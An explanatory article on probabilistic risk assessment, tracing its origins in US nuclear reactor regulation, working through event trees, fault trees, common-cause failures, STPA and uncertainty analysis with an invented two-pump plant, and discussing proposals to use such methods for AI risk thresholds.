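# Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI Systems: Methods, Uncertainty and Public Criticism

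## What probabilistic risk assessment is and why it was invented

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured estimate of what can go wrong with a technology, how likely it is and how severe the consequences would be. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear reactors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full-scale example, the WASH-1400 study, in 1975. The aerospace and chemical industries use similar methods, and researchers have since proposed versions for artificial intelligence.

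Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones. This doesn't work for a technology that is new, or whose worst accidents are so rare that nobody has seen one. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for such cases. The analyst splits a possible accident into steps, estimates how likely each step is, and combines the estimates into a probability for the whole accident.

### The three questions

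The usual definition of risk in this field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, in which Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Bartel (2016) notes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the NRC, that the agency still uses these questions.

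Each answer to the first question is a scenario, meaning one sequence of events that leads from a first disturbance to a harm. Attach a likelihood and a consequence to it and the result is a triplet. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ the damage it does. Each scenario is a category of events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The analyst has to define the categories so that no event falls into two of them.

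Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as a list of bad things that could happen, without their likelihoods. In their example, the ocean is equally hazardous to everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

### Frequencies, expected losses and curves

The middle slot can hold either a frequency or a probability, and people often confuse the two. A frequency is a count per unit of time, such as 0.01 accidents a year. It can be larger than one, since a plant might lose outside power three times a year. A probability lies between zero and one and needs a stated period. If accidents arrive independently at a steady frequency f, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−ft). At 0.01 accidents a year, that probability is just under 1% for a single year, which is nearly the same number as the frequency, but about 33% over forty years.

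Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency, which one could measure at least in a thought experiment with many repetitions, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. They define the probability scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blind draw will give a coupon numbered 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for a horse race or a meltdown. One can therefore assign a probability to a frequency. For example, an engineer might be 90% confident that a certain accident happens less than once in 10,000 years.

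The simplest way to boil a set of triplets down is to multiply each likelihood by its damage and add up the products. This gives the expected loss, in deaths or euros per year. It is a useful number, but it hides a good deal. Suppose Technology A has an accident about once in ten years that kills 5 people, and another about once in a hundred years that kills 50. Technology B has an accident about once in a thousand years that kills 100 people, and another about once in ten thousand years that kills 9,000. The expected losses are

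A: (0.1 × 5) + (0.01 × 50) = 1 death a year

B: (0.001 × 100) + (0.0001 × 9,000) = 1 death a year

Few people would call these the same risk. An exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve, shows the difference by plotting how often losses reach or exceed each size. To draw the curve for each technology, an analyst ranks its scenarios from worst to mildest and adds up their frequencies in that order.

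| Accidents that kill at least | Technology A, per year | Technology B, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| 50 people | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| 100 people | 0 | 0.0011 |
| 9,000 people | 0 | 0.0001 |

A is worse at the top of the table and B at the bottom. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, and reject the common formula of probability times consequence. They point out that when two risk curves cross, neither risk is simply bigger. An analyst can still rank them by deciding how bad each size of loss is, but the ranking then depends on that decision.

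A regulator still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a line that limited the likelihood of each size of radioactive release. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Farmer made the line stricter for large releases because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones. Giving big accidents this extra weight is a value judgement that a calculation of frequencies cannot supply.

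### Accidents that nobody has seen

A town near Technology B has about a 96% chance of going forty years without an accident. The technology's record there would then look exactly like that of a perfectly safe one.

An accident-free record of n years is good evidence against accident frequencies above 3/n a year, because at a frequency of 3/n the chance of such a record is e^(−3), or about 5%. It provides very little evidence about lower frequencies. Showing by counting alone that a reactor melts down less than once in a million years would take about three million reactor-years without a meltdown, or three thousand years of running a thousand reactors.

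But there may be data on the parts of an accident even when there is none on the whole. Pumps fail to start and valves stick fairly often, and power lines go down in storms. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US government's reactor safety committee, used the parts to estimate how often a reactor would have an ordinary disturbance and then fail to shut down. Such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler estimated that emergency shutdown failed about once in a thousand attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident per thousand reactor-years, so a country with a thousand reactors should expect one every year.

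In the same dispute, General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the regulator, called that figure "nonsense". Epler had allowed for a fire or a manufacturing defect that disables several backups together. Ignoring such shared causes can make the calculated risk far too low. If five devices each fail once in a thousand attempts and their failures are treated as independent, the calculated chance of all five failing together is one in a thousand trillion.

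Critics of WASH-1400 said that the true list of accident scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add a category called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of. They would estimate its frequency from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet, since any that had would be listed under its own name. This makes the list logically complete, but it loses much of the method's advantage in practice, because an accident that nobody has imagined has no known parts to count. The estimate then rests only on the absence of such accidents so far, which the 3/n rule shows is weak evidence when a technology is young.

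### Reactor safety before 1975

The United States first tried to protect people from reactor accidents by keeping them far from reactors. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a committee of outside experts on reactor safety. The committee proposed an empty zone around each reactor whose radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. The rule failed almost at once at Hanford, the remote site in Washington State where the government made plutonium, because the zones extended beyond the site's boundary.

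In 1953, General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford, which the company ran, suggested a method very close to modern PRA. The reasoning was that a disaster is the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so one could study each link separately and then combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers, because staff could not imagine all the paths to failure and the failure data did not suit the statistics. According to Bartel, the statisticians and the reactor engineers also did not know each other's subjects.

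So regulators relied on deterministic design, in which the designer listed "credible" accidents and showed that the plant would withstand each one. The list included loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. Calling an accident credible meant judging its probability, but nobody had to put a number on it. In 1956 the chairman of the safety committee told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment" (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*).

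Congress wanted more than that, because it was about to insure the industry. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. So in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory produced a worst-case study, the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. It assumed that a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts suddenly lost its cooling water, and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, failed. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the toll at up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The insurance law that Congress passed that year added $500 million of public cover, so the worst-case property damage was more than twelve times the total cover.

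To estimate how likely the accident was, the AEC polled experts and arrived at roughly one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Some of the experts refused to give any number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that one existed. WASH-740 therefore described a scenario and its consequences with almost no information about likelihood, which in Kaplan and Garrick's terms made it a description of a hazard. Opponents of nuclear power could quote the estimated deaths without a likelihood that anyone trusted.

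By the time of an update in 1964–65, reactors had grown, and the estimated toll rose to 45,000 deaths. Wellock describes two attempts by the AEC to put this figure in context by estimating the probability of a major accident. In the first, a contractor with very little operating data could conclude only that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two a year. The second attempt combined judgement with failure data and gave a probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. Even the highest probability in that range was 200,000 times lower than the limit from the first attempt. The AEC did not publish the update.

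Regulators did not need to know the probability of a meltdown as long as they believed the containment building would hold, because then even a melted core would harm nobody outside. They lost that confidence in 1966. Utilities were ordering plants of up to 1,000 electrical megawatts when nobody had run one much above 200, and the safety committee realised that the molten core of such a large reactor might burn through the reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor. A task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable, but that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling did.

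Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the industry could therefore no longer argue that a catastrophe was impossible. It had to argue that one was possible but very unlikely, so someone had to say how unlikely. The answer now depended on the emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. In small-scale experiments in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the system. The test core was only nine inches long, so this was poor evidence about a real reactor, but there was not much better. Meanwhile, Senator Mike Gravel was asking to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused and promised a new study instead, this time with probabilities.

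### Why researchers propose it for AI

AI developers have so far mostly measured the hazard by testing what a model can do, for instance whether it can find flaws in software or give instructions for making a toxin. They compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A risk threshold instead limits the probability or expected amount of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

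A model's risk can be higher or lower than its capabilities suggest. How much harm a capable model does depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold needlessly strict, or too lax if two abilities that look harmless separately are dangerous together.

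Kaplan and Garrick thought it made no sense to call a risk acceptable by itself, because a sensible person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it. This reasoning works well when the same person bears the risk and receives the benefits. But when a company releases an AI model, it collects the revenue while strangers bear much of the danger. A risk threshold at least defines the limit in terms of harm to those strangers, and setting it in advance prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. However, a firm limit also gives the company a reason to understate the risk in its estimate.

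Koessler and her co-authors favour risk thresholds in principle but consider present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. As a compromise, they suggest deciding how much risk is tolerable, modelling the paths from a capability to the harm, and finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers test against day to day. The compromise is sensible, but the modelling is a PRA, so unreliable estimates still affect where the threshold is set.

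It is harder to tell whether PRA can work well for AI than it was for reactors. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, object that the classical method assumes engineers can list the ways a system fails, while a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A language model also has no components like pumps and valves, each with its own failure rate. But some of the harms involve steps that can be counted. A criminal who uses AI to attack a company still has to break into its network, move through it and steal something, and criminals did all of this long before they had AI. The records of those attacks are incomplete because they include only the incidents that somebody noticed and chose to report.

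## Building an accident probability from event trees and fault trees

Analysts doing a full PRA repeat Epler's kind of multiplication for thousands of sequences, and much of the difficulty is knowing which numbers they can validly multiply. An invented plant with two backup pumps shows the procedure and how it can give an answer eleven times too low.

### From a disturbance to an end state

The analyst begins by listing initiating events, the disturbances that can start an accident. For a US reactor the list includes pipe breaks that drain the cooling water, loss of power from the grid, and loss of the main water supply to the steam generators. It also includes fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds. The analyst can group events that require the same safeguards to keep the list manageable.

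In the invented plant, the normal cooling system stops about once a century, or 0.01 times a year. Two backup pumps should then start. Either can cool the reactor alone, and each fails with probability 0.01. If both fail, the core melts.

An event tree follows the initiating event forward. It splits at each safeguard into a branch for success and a branch for failure, and every path finishes in an end state, for which Jackson and colleagues give core damage and safe shutdown as examples. For a path on which safeguards A and B both fail,

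frequency of the path = frequency of the initiating event × P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed)

Each probability has to be conditional on everything earlier on the path, including the initiating event. If the grid has gone down, a pump that runs only on grid power will fail too, even if it has been well maintained.

If the two pumps fail independently, the accident frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per year.

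### Gates and cut sets

To calculate a safeguard's failure probability from those of its parts, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure of the safeguard (the "top event") and works backward. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the NRC's textbook, tells the analyst to look for the immediate causes of the top event, then the immediate causes of those, and to stop at parts for which failure data exist.

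Gates join the levels of the tree. Under an AND gate, the fault above happens only if all the faults below it happen. In one of the handbook's examples, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Under an OR gate, any one of the faults below is enough: a valve may be shut because it broke, because somebody closed it by mistake, or because a test is under way. If the faults below the gate are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the formulas are

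AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Adding the fault probabilities at an OR gate is a good approximation when they are small, because the faults then rarely coincide. For two faults with a probability of 0.01 each, the exact answer is 0.0199 and the sum is 0.02, so the approximation slightly overstates the probability of failure.

It is tempting to start at the bottom and calculate upward one gate at a time. This goes wrong when the same part appears in two places. Suppose that each pump's failure probability of 0.01 is made up of 0.009 for its own mechanical faults (M₁ and M₂) and 0.001 for faults in an electrical panel (E) that feeds both pumps. Calculating gate by gate gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the loss of both pumps, as if each had its own panel. The correct way is to simplify the logic before putting in any numbers. Writing "+" for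 "or" and "×" for "and",

(M₁ + E) × (M₂ + E) = E + (M₁ × M₂)

The combinations M₁ × E and M₂ × E can be removed because a panel fault causes the top event by itself. This leaves the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. The two here are the panel fault alone and both mechanical faults together. Adding their probabilities gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, about eleven times the gate-by-gate answer.

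Minimal cut sets are useful even without probabilities, since a cut set with only one member is a single fault that defeats the whole safeguard. But a tree can have an enormous number of them. Vesely and colleagues mention one with 299 basic faults, 324 gates and more than 64 million minimal cut sets. Analysts therefore drop the larger sets, because the product of several small probabilities is tiny. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the faults are independent, and four identical valves may all fail from the same cause. WASH-1400 kept only cut sets of one or two members when it calculated independent failures, and examined the larger ones just for shared causes. A drawback of dropping cut sets by size is that analysts can't tell how much probability they have left out.

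### Pumps that fail together

A shared electrical panel appears on the plant's drawings, but two pumps may also have less visible things in common, such as a manufacturer, a maintenance crew with the wrong instructions, or a room that floods. When several safeguards that were meant to be independent fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They can rarely list all the possible reasons, so they add one entry to the fault tree for "something disables both pumps" and estimate its probability from past failures.

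The simplest way to do this is the beta-factor model. A fraction β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable all the pumps at once, and the rest are independent. If each pump fails with probability q,

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, the same as for the shared panel. The accident frequency becomes 0.01 × 0.001081, or about 11 in a million per year, compared with one in a million when we assumed independence.

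With β at 0.1, adding a third identical pump would cut the accident frequency by only about 7%, because the shared causes that disable the first two pumps would disable the third as well. If the pumps failed independently, the third would cut the frequency a hundredfold. A pump of a different make, installed in a different room, would help more than another identical one.

The beta-factor model is crude because a shared cause might disable only two pumps out of three. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which can assign separate probabilities to such partial failures. Vesely and colleagues warn that when every cut set needs at least two failures, a calculation that assumes independence may give a probability far below the true value. They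 consider such results useful for comparing designs, but not as absolute probabilities.

### From a melted core to deaths

Thousands of paths may lead to core damage. To avoid working out the consequences of each one separately, the analyst groups them by what affects the harm outside the plant, such as whether the containment holds, how much radioactive material escapes and how soon. A consequence model then estimates where the wind would carry the material, how many people live there and how quickly they could leave.

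Suppose the invented plant's containment fails in 10% of meltdowns, the wind blows toward a town on 20% of days, and a large release on one of those days kills 1,000 people.

| End state | Frequency if pumps are independent | Frequency if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.9 in a million per year | 9.7 in a million per year |
| Large release, wind away from the town | 0.08 in a million per year | 0.86 in a million per year |
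| Large release over the town | 0.02 in a million per year | 0.22 in a million per year |

The analyst repeats this for every initiating event and adds up the frequencies to draw the exceedance curve. The mistake about the pumps made every row wrong by a factor of eleven. The 10% figure for containment failure could contain a similar mistake, because it has to be the chance of failure *given* a meltdown. A containment that is very reliable in normal operation may be less reliable with a molten core inside it.

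### Where the inputs come from

For ordinary equipment, most inputs come from counting past events. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives figures for US nuclear plants on how often each type of component fails, how often equipment is out of service for testing or maintenance, and how often initiating events occur. Most of the data are from 2006 to 2020, but many initiating events were so rare that their estimates needed data from longer periods. The NRC uses the results in its risk models. The figures are industry averages, so a badly maintained plant may do worse. For a new design with no record, an analyst has to borrow figures from similar equipment and judge how similar it is.

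Tests matter for equipment that normally stands idle, because a fault in a backup pump stays hidden until somebody tries to start it. If a pump develops faults at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, it will be broken about λT/2 of the time. A pump with a 2% chance of breaking each month, tested monthly, is therefore unavailable 1% of the time, which is the figure in the example. If staff test both pumps on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the test, and the average probability that both are broken is 1.33 in 10,000 even if their faults are independent. Testing them two weeks apart reduces this to 0.83 in 10,000.

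None of these numbers is very precise. Vesely and colleagues say that the order of magnitude is what matters for a failure rate, and analysts usually enter a range of values instead of a single one.

Common-cause failures are much harder to quantify because they are rare. Suppose that plants with paired pumps report 100 pump failures, of which 90 involved one pump alone and 10 came from five incidents that disabled both. Then β is 0.1, but it depends on only five incidents. With two such incidents instead of five, β would have been about 0.04 and the calculated accident frequency about half as high. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of failure reports, as a compromise between keeping the data recent and having enough of it. Splitting the failures by cause, as a newer model does, leaves even fewer in each group. The Electric Power Research Institute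 (2026), which does research for electricity companies, notes that many of that model's parameters mostly reflect analysts' initial assumptions.

Estimating human error takes even more judgement. In SPAR-H, one of the methods in the NRC's handbook, the analyst decides whether a task involves working out what is wrong, carrying out an action, or both. This gives a basic error probability, which the analyst adjusts for conditions such as stress or lack of time. Suppose that operators at the invented plant could connect a fire engine's pump if both backup pumps failed, and that the analyst thinks they would fail to do so one time in ten. The estimated accident frequency drops from 1.1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in a million per year, so this one judgement about how people would behave in an emergency almost cancels the effect of common-cause failure.

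Errors can share causes too. If an accident requires two independent mistakes, each with a probability of 0.01, the probability of both is 1 in 10,000. But a crew that has misunderstood the accident may well get the next step wrong for the same reason. If crews that make the first mistake also make the second half of the time, the probability of both is 1 in 200. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its analysts check for such links and sets a minimum error probability for a single action.

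### Which part contributes most

Plant owners want to know what to fix, and for this they use importance measures. The simplest is the share of the total that involves a given part:

importance of a part = (sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain it) ÷ (probability of the top event)

In the example with β = 0.1, the shared causes have an importance of 0.001/0.001081, or 93%. Pump 1's own faults matter only in combination with pump 2's, so their importance is 7%. Halving each pump's probability of breaking down on its own would lower the accident frequency by about 6%, while halving the probability of a failure from shared causes would lower it by 46%.

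A part with a low share can still be important. If a mechanic takes pump 1 apart, the plant depends entirely on pump 2, and the accident frequency rises to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 per year, which is nine times the usual level. Analysts call this ratio the risk achievement worth, and here it is a good reason to keep the repair short.

Importance measures are in some ways more trustworthy than the total. If the analyst's frequency for the initiating event is wrong by a factor of five, the total is wrong by the same factor, but the shares don't change. However, a missing dependence distorts the shares too. In the version of the example without common causes, the only cut set is the pair of pumps, so each pump has an importance of 100%. The owner would then spend money on better pumps, when the main problem is the causes that can make both fail together.

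### Where the method breaks down

Estimates of β come mostly from routine operation and tests, which may not resemble an accident. Suppose that one in a hundred failures of the normal cooling system is caused by a flood that also disables both backup pumps. Such floods would cause 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, nine times the frequency of all the other accidents in the example combined. An analyst who treats all failures of normal cooling as one kind of event, regardless of cause, will miss these accidents.

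Operators also do things that are not in the procedures. They may save a plant with equipment not meant for the purpose, or misread their instruments and turn off a pump that is working. An analyst can add a branch for an action once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can list in advance all the clever or mistaken things a frightened crew might do, so the estimated accident probability can be too high or too low.

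Unlike a pump, software does not wear out, and it normally does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs in the same state. Two controllers running identical code can therefore make the same mistake at the same moment, so installing a spare offers little protection against such mistakes. The program's failure probability is the probability that the plant enters a situation the programmers handled wrongly. Years of smooth running in normal conditions provide little evidence about that probability. Design errors similarly exist from the first day in every plant of the same design.

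Finally, the list of scenarios is never complete. Studying near misses can partly remedy this. The NRC's handbook draws on analyses of more than 900 "precursors", events since 1969 that could have become accidents. Analysts can use such events to check whether the trees include what really happens and to estimate how close an accident was. At the invented plant, a near miss would be normal cooling stopping and pump 1 failing while pump 2 works. If the pumps were independent, the chance of a meltdown once pump 1 had failed was 1%. With β at 0.1, it was 0.001081/0.01, or about 11%, because whatever stopped pump 1 might also have stopped pump 2.

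### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a more basic problem than missing branches. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) argued that traditional methods treat an accident as a chain of failures in a fixed design, so they account poorly for complex human decisions, software errors or the way an organisation is run. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, adds flawed requirements and bad interactions between components to the causes that fault trees overlook. Thomas calls the results component interaction accidents, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

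*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of teaching slides, describes a chemical reactor that becomes dangerous if catalyst enters it while no cooling water is flowing through the condenser. Suppose a computer controls the catalyst and water valves and is programmed to leave everything as it is whenever an alarm sounds. It opens the catalyst valve, but an alarm sounds elsewhere in the plant before it can open the water valve. The water valve stays closed, and the reactor overheats. The valves, the computer and the alarm have all worked as intended, so a record of component failures would not reveal this hazard.

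Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis based on control loops. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps. The analyst first decides which losses and hazards to consider. Next comes a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which can include managers as well as operators and computers. The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe, and finally looks for scenarios in which that would happen. For the water valve, the third step might go like this:

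| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The computer leaves the water valve shut with catalyst in the reactor |
| Giving it creates the hazard | The computer closes the water valve with catalyst in the reactor |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The computer opens the water valve after the catalyst valve |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The computer stops opening the water valve before enough water can flow |

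In the last step, the analyst looks especially for cases where the controller's model of the process is wrong. For example, the computer might treat the water as flowing because it has sent the command to open the valve, even though there is no flow meter to confirm the flow.

*STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) says that STPA finds more causes than traditional analysis, many of them involving no failure at all. This is plausible, since the analyst has to ask about commands that a list of broken parts would leave out. But Leveson invented the method, and a longer list of causes is not always better. Thomas, who considers STPA very effective on real systems, acknowledged in 2012 that it had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. Leveson and Thomas have since published a practical manual, *STPA Handbook* (2018).

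Fault trees are also less limited in principle than the criticism suggests. Vesely and colleagues already distinguished a failure from a "command fault", in which a part works properly but at the wrong time. Their example is a Civil War general who sent three successive messages by three riders, who all arrived but in the wrong order, and the battle went worse as a result. An analyst could put "computer waits before opening the water valve" into a fault tree in the same way. Leveson's criticism is more convincing about practice, because an analyst who works from records of broken parts has little reason to think of that entry and would have no data for its probability.

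The main reply to Leveson is that STPA finds hazards but gives no probabilities. A designer has less need of probabilities when a hazard can be removed cheaply, for example by having the computer open the water valve first. But they matter a great deal when there are forty hazards and money to fix ten, or when a regulator has to compare a plant with a risk threshold. Touzet and colleagues, who want to adapt both STPA and fault trees to AI, argue that analysts need estimates to support real trade-offs and scenarios to give a full picture of the risk. An analyst can use STPA to find the scenarios and then try to put probabilities on them. But maintenance logs don't record how often programmers misunderstand a chemical process, so many of those probabilities would have to come from expert judgement.

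## Representing uncertainty and carrying it through to the result

A probability based on judgement, or on five past incidents, can easily be wrong by a factor of three or ten. A PRA multiplies and adds many such numbers, so the errors may compound or partly cancel. To find out how far off the total could be, analysts replace each uncertain number with a range of weighted values and calculate the resulting range of totals.

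### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose engineers know that a kind of pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts. They still can't tell whether it will start tomorrow. This is aleatory uncertainty, the variation that remains even when people understand a process well. If the engineers don't know whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in thirty, they also have epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Testing such pumps a few thousand more times would remove most of the epistemic uncertainty but wouldn't reduce the aleatory uncertainty.

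The distinction matters most when many reactors share the same unknown, because having more reactors evens out chance but not a mistake that applies to all of them. If 100 reactors of one design run for 30 years, and each has a serious accident once in a thousand years on average, we should expect about three accidents, with only a 5% chance of none. If the design is instead probably perfectly safe, but has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that causes an accident once in a hundred years on average at each reactor, the expected number is still three. In that case there will probably be no accidents, but if the flaw exists there will be about thirty.

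The boundary between chance and lack of knowledge depends partly on the model. Wind direction is a matter of chance in a study that covers a whole year, but a forecaster can often predict tomorrow's. *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (Apostolakis, 1990) argues, as Kaplan and Garrick did, for treating probability as a degree of belief. Analysts can then describe chance events with event trees and fault trees, and express their uncertainty about the inputs as probability distributions.

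### Where lack of knowledge enters a risk model

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2017) divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns numerical inputs such as failure rates and human error probabilities. It arises because failures are rare and the records are ambiguous. A maintenance log may record a pump fault without enough detail to tell whether the pump would still have worked in an accident.

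Model uncertainty arises when something can reasonably be represented in several ways and experts disagree about which is right. For example, they may not know whether a reactor needs one pump or two in a certain emergency. At the invented plant, we assumed that either pump could cool the reactor alone. If it needs both, the accident frequency rises from 11 to about 190 in a million per year, even though the pumps are just as reliable as before.

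Completeness uncertainty concerns scenarios that the analysis left out. An analysis of a nuclear plant may deliberately omit earthquakes or cover only accidents at full power, and the analyst can often show that the missing part is too small to matter. Other scenarios are missing because nobody has thought of them. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018) says the size of an unanalysed contribution to risk is difficult, if not impossible, to determine, and gives the influence of organisational performance as an example for which no method exists. The agency relies on safety margins, monitoring and several layers of protection to guard against unknown scenarios.

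Analysts have good methods for parameter uncertainty. They usually handle model uncertainty by choosing one model and checking whether a different choice would change the decision. If a model is public, peer-reviewed and widely adopted, the NRC may accept it as a "consensus model", and the plant's owner does not have to consider alternatives. This avoids a lot of argument, but experts can agree on a model that is wrong.

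### Six levels of treatment

Not every decision needs a full analysis of uncertainty. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, which the invented plant can illustrate.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | A meltdown could release radioactive material |
| 1 | The worst case | A release kills everyone in the town |
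| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A release kills 1,000 people |
| 3 | A best estimate | The most likely number of deaths next year is zero |
| 4 | One exceedance curve | 1,000 deaths happen 0.22 times in a million years |
| 5 | A family of exceedance curves | That frequency is probably between 0.02 and 2 in a million years |

Level 0 is enough if the owner can remove the hazard cheaply. WASH-740 was roughly at Level 1, and one can nearly always imagine a worse case than the one a Level 1 analysis assumes. Level 3 reassures readers about almost any rare disaster, because the most likely outcome is that it doesn't happen. Level 4 averages over the epistemic uncertainty, so a reader can't tell a well-supported frequency from a guess, but Level 5 shows the difference.

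### Why the median can mislead

For a failure rate that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows the familiar bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm,

95th percentile = median × e^(1.645σ)

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose the frequency of an accident has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 100,000 per year and a 95th percentile ten times higher, or 1 in 10,000. Then σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40, and the mean is e^(0.98) = 2.7 times the median, or 2.7 in 100,000. About 40% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of values.

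If the safety limit were 2 in 100,000, somebody who reported only the median would say that the plant met it comfortably. But the mean is the right number for predicting accidents. With a thousand such plants, we should expect 0.027 accidents a year, not 0.01. The gap widens quickly as knowledge gets worse:

| 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 8.5 |
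| 100 | 50 |

The NRC compares mean values with its acceptance guidelines, which usefully makes uncertainty count against a plant. But the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, which analysts know least about, so it makes sense to report percentiles too. Percentiles help only if the distribution is wide enough, and reviewers concluded in 1978 that WASH-1400 had greatly understated its error bands.

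### Combining distributions by simulation

Except in simple cases, no neat formula exists for combining distributions, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the accident frequency, stores the answer and repeats this thousands of times. At the invented plant, one run might draw 0.02 failures of normal cooling a year, a pump failure probability of 0.005 and a β of 0.2, which give about 20 accidents in a million years. The next run might draw 0.006, 0.015 and 0.05, which give about 6. The stored answers form a distribution for the accident frequency, from which the analyst can take the mean and the percentiles.

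Regulators and researchers also use the technique beyond reactors. US rules on radioactive waste disposal require random samples from across the entire range of each input (reproduced in J. J. Keller, 2025). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply the same sampling to AI, using experts' estimates of each input's most likely value and confidence interval.

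Simulation avoids the overestimate that comes from combining worst cases. Suppose a result is the product of three independent lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile three times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives a figure 27 times the median result. Three such high values seldom occur together, so the chance of exceeding that figure is about 1 in 450. The 95th percentile of the product is 6.7 times its median.

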